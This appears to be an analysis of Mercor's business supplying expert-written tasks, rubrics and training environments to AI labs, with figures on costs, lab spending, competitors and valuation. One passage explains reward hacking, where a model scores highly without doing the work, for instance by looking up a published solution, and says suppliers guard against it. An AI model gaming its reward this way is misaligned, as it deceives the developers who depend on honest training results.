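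Some of this is already happening. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Such founders lose business when labs build their own environments, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the trend. In TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, Jennifer Li of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says that all the big labs build environments in-house but also look to outside suppliers because the work is so complex. Her firm invests in AI start-ups, so she has more of an interest in the second claim than in the first.

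Labs have practical reasons to keep outsourcing. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that teaching a model to use a computer requires a lot of routine software engineering, such as copying existing websites, which labs can be slow to do themselves. A lab may also need a hundred tax lawyers for only a few weeks. In-house teams will probably take the work closest to the lab's own skills, such as AI research tasks, and leave much of the work in law, medicine and finance to suppliers.

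Labs can also get data from companies whose software people already use at work. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. They think such partners probably help build environments or tasks. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes a founder with a profitable app whose friend at the Chinese lab DeepSeek advised him to sell his users' data instead. Sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a work task. People produce these records in their ordinary jobs, so nobody has to pay an expert to invent them.

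### What environments change for experts

Suppose a lab wants its model to be better at spreadsheets. Engineers build a working imitation of Excel, and somebody writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region. The model attempts the task many times, a program compares each result with a reference solution, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely.

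According to 茄子, some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain settings because software does the scoring. Each attempt does take fewer human hours, but a lab needs many tasks, and they stop being useful over time.

Common training methods compare better attempts at a task with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Training raises the success rate, and at around 70% a lab might discard the task and move on to harder ones. Labs therefore use up their existing tasks as models improve, which is the best reason to think that progress alone will not end the demand for new ones.

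The tasks also need checking. If the model never succeeds, another person may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show it is possible. Somebody must also look for ways a model could get a high score without doing the work, such as looking up a published solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Another said that writing good tasks depends more on knowing the field and prompting well than on knowing machine learning.

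Most tasks cost a lab between $200 and $2,000. At Mercor's October 2025 average pay and a 33% margin, a lab pays about $127 for an hour of an expert's time, so that price covers roughly 1.6 to 16 hours of work. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If that is roughly right, a lab that saves a few hundred dollars by buying a carelessly made task risks wasting far more on computing.

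None of this guarantees work for Mercor's current contractors. As models learn to do ordinary tasks, the work shifts to harder ones, which fewer people can write, and those people can charge more. PYMNTS reports a rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, which fits this pattern.

### Deeptune

On 9 July 2026 Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that builds environments. Foody writes that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of enterprise applications. Barber and Denain put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, and of a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack at around $300,000. At those prices, 200 copies would cost between $4 million and $60 million. Dina notes that Foody had backed Deeptune, so he may have gained personally from the sale.

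One copied application can hold hundreds of tasks, and Mercor can sell it to more than one customer. Deeptune is therefore the most concrete support for the higher margins Mercor has forecast. But two founders say labs pay roughly four to five times as much for an exclusive environment. Mercor would have to sell the same environment to four or five labs to earn as much as it would from one exclusive sale, and only about half a dozen companies buy this kind of data in bulk.

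Coding models also make it easier for a lab or a rival to copy an application. For now, the copies are often poor. One lab researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning suppliers let a model write the software without checking it properly. As coding models improve, Deeptune's head start will matter less, and Mercor will have to rely more on the quality of its tasks and grading.

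### Automated grading

A model can learn programming by trial and error with little human grading, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature, notes that financial analysis and advertising copy have no such objective test. The labs have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, which are grading criteria that can serve as a test. A rubric already replaces much of the work of the expert who wrote it, and a model that could write equally good rubrics would replace most of the rest.

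Even programming tests have needed a lot of repair. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that human developers had screened. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has stopped using it, and that a check of 138 of the problems found substantive faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked out problems that its model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Suppliers can cite this as evidence that automatic tests need more expert attention, but it also shows that a test can be faulty even after people have been paid to check it.

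Huxiu also describes labs becoming stricter buyers. They calculate the return on each purchase, train models with and without a batch of data to see what it contributed, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was bad. Good suppliers should benefit. But a lab that can measure the value of Mercor's rubrics can also test whether rubrics written by its own model work as well. If they do, the lab would have little reason to keep paying $127 an hour.

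Foody replies that professional work requires knowing both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it under its own systems, policies and standards. General knowledge is more exposed to automation, because models acquire more of it with each generation. A model cannot learn from general training how one bank wants its loan files arranged. This is a good argument for a business that sells to banks, but the labs provide nearly all of Mercor's revenue, and they mostly want general knowledge.

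### What the labs spend

The labs do not publish their budgets for human data. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature, cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that put that year's spending at more than $10 billion, most of it by about five companies. Mercor's 2025 revenue would be less than 4% of that, leaving plenty of room to take business from competitors. But the estimate may be too high. Contrary Research cites a figure of $3.8 billion for the whole data-labelling industry in 2024, so either spending nearly tripled in a year or the two estimates count different things.

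OpenAI's forecast that it will spend less on training data is probably out of date. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes projections in which training data costs $500 million "this year" and later falls to $200 million a year. "This year" was very probably 2024, because the projected $14 billion loss and revenue of $100 billion in about 2029 both match forecasts The Information reported in October 2024. By September 2025, The Information was reporting that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments alone. The discussion did not commit Anthropic to that spending, but it is better evidence of where spending was heading than a forecast made before most of the current demand for environments existed.

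Computing costs far more than data. Barber and Denain give a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. A lab would save little by cutting its data budget, especially if worse data then wasted some of its computing.

Mercor's income from the labs may be uneven even if their budgets grow. Contracts for environments are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and because the terms are so short, a lab can reduce its orders within months. Mercor is well protected against an ordinary lull at one lab, because it serves several labs whose gaps between training projects need not coincide, and it does not pay contractors while they wait. It is much less protected when the labs all change their methods at about the same time, as they did when they took up environments.

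Chinese labs would add some demand. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which cites Forbes. If Mercor won all of that spending, it would equal a sixth of the $3 billion run rate that Sacra estimates for October. Mercor would also face local competitors such as UniPat, which is less than a year old. According to Huxiu, UniPat was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation.

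### Appen, Scale AI and Sama

Appen, an Australian company that supplied Google with people to rate and label data, is a clear example of a supplier losing a dominant customer. In January 2024 it told the Australian stock exchange that Google was ending their contract following a strategic review and that all the work would stop by 19 March. Google accounted for $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023, or about 30%.

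Mercor also depends on a few technology companies that can leave at short notice. But Appen was already shrinking from its 2022 revenue of $388 million when Google left. At June's level, losing 30% of revenue would cost Mercor about $50 million a month, less than the monthly revenue it had added since the start of the year. The same loss would do much more damage after growth stopped, because Mercor would have no new orders to replace the lost revenue.

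Scale AI was much stronger than Appen when its customers left. SemiAnalysis puts Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, from all the major labs, though Bloomberg reported about $870 million. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, at a valuation of more than $29 billion. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship. OpenAI confirmed that it was also winding down its work with Scale, but said it had started before the deal. Google and OpenAI had good reason to worry that a supplier half-owned by Meta would know what they were training their models to do. SemiAnalysis now says Meta has mostly absorbed Scale.

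The labs kept buying human data after they dropped Scale, which is a good sign for the industry, and Mercor was among the companies ready to sell it to them. But they dropped a leading supplier quickly, and for a reason unrelated to the quality of its work, so any one supplier is at risk. Mercor holds the same kind of secrets as Scale, and Meta paused its work with Mercor after the March 2026 breach put them at risk. Nvidia, which also develops models, is now a Mercor shareholder, but the whole November round amounts to less than 4% of the company, so Nvidia has far less influence there than Meta has at Scale.

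*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the data-labelling company is winding down, according to a letter to its creditors. Sama cited lawsuits, and nothing in its explanation suggests that losing a large customer caused the collapse. Its failure is more relevant to the class actions that Mercor's contractors have brought than to Mercor's dependence on a few customers, though Mercor has far more money to fight or settle lawsuits.

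### The price investors paid

Investors knew much of this when they put $750 million into Mercor in the November round, at a valuation of $20 billion. Gross profit is a better basis than revenue for judging that valuation, because about two-thirds of gross revenue goes to contractors. June's run rate of $2 billion and a 33% margin give an annualized gross profit of $660 million, so the valuation was about 30 times gross profit.

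The multiple depends heavily on using June's revenue. 20VC reports that the run rate doubled from $1 billion in four months, which would put February's revenue at about $83 million. If January brought in about $73 million, the half-year total leaves an average of $97 million for March, April and May, and June's revenue would have been about 70% higher than that average. The table uses a 33% margin for everything except the 2030 forecast, which uses Mercor's own 56%.

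| Basis | Annual gross profit | $20 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, doubled | $405 million | 49 |
| June 2026 run rate | $660 million | 30 |
| Sacra's estimate for October 2026 | $990 million | 20 |
| Mercor's forecast for 2030 | $38.6 billion | 0.5 |

If investors fully believed the 2030 forecast, they were paying very little, about half of a single year's forecast gross profit. The price makes more sense if they gave the forecast a small chance of coming true, or expected Mercor to achieve only a fraction of it. Reports of talks at $20 billion date from July, so the price also seems not to have risen while revenue grew through the summer and autumn.

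The investors' judgement deserves some weight, because they had access to documents the public has not seen and put their own or their clients' money at risk. But venture investors expect many of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, so they can sensibly invest in a company that will probably disappoint them. Benchmark, Felicis and General Catalyst already owned shares, so a higher valuation increases the paper value of their holdings. Among the other investors, Nvidia is reportedly a customer, and Salesforce makes some of the software that labs most want their models to learn. Mercor's list of investors does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

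Much of the published analysis comes from people with money in the industry or with clients who invest in it. Felicis owns shares in Mercor, as does Sapphire Ventures, Jai Das's firm. Contrary Research belongs to a venture capital firm. Sacra and SemiAnalysis sell research to investors, who may value a sceptical report as much as an enthusiastic one, but both stand to sell more while the sector attracts attention. Epoch AI has no comparable stake in Mercor, though many of the people Barber and Denain interviewed run companies that sell environments.

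For the new investors to triple their money, Mercor would have to be worth $60 billion, ignoring any new shares. If the market then valued it at ten times gross profit, it would need a gross profit of $6 billion a year. That would take about $18 billion of annual revenue at a 33% margin, or $13 billion at the 46% that Mercor forecasts for 2027. Both figures exceed the roughly $10 billion that all the labs together were thought to be spending on human data in 2025.
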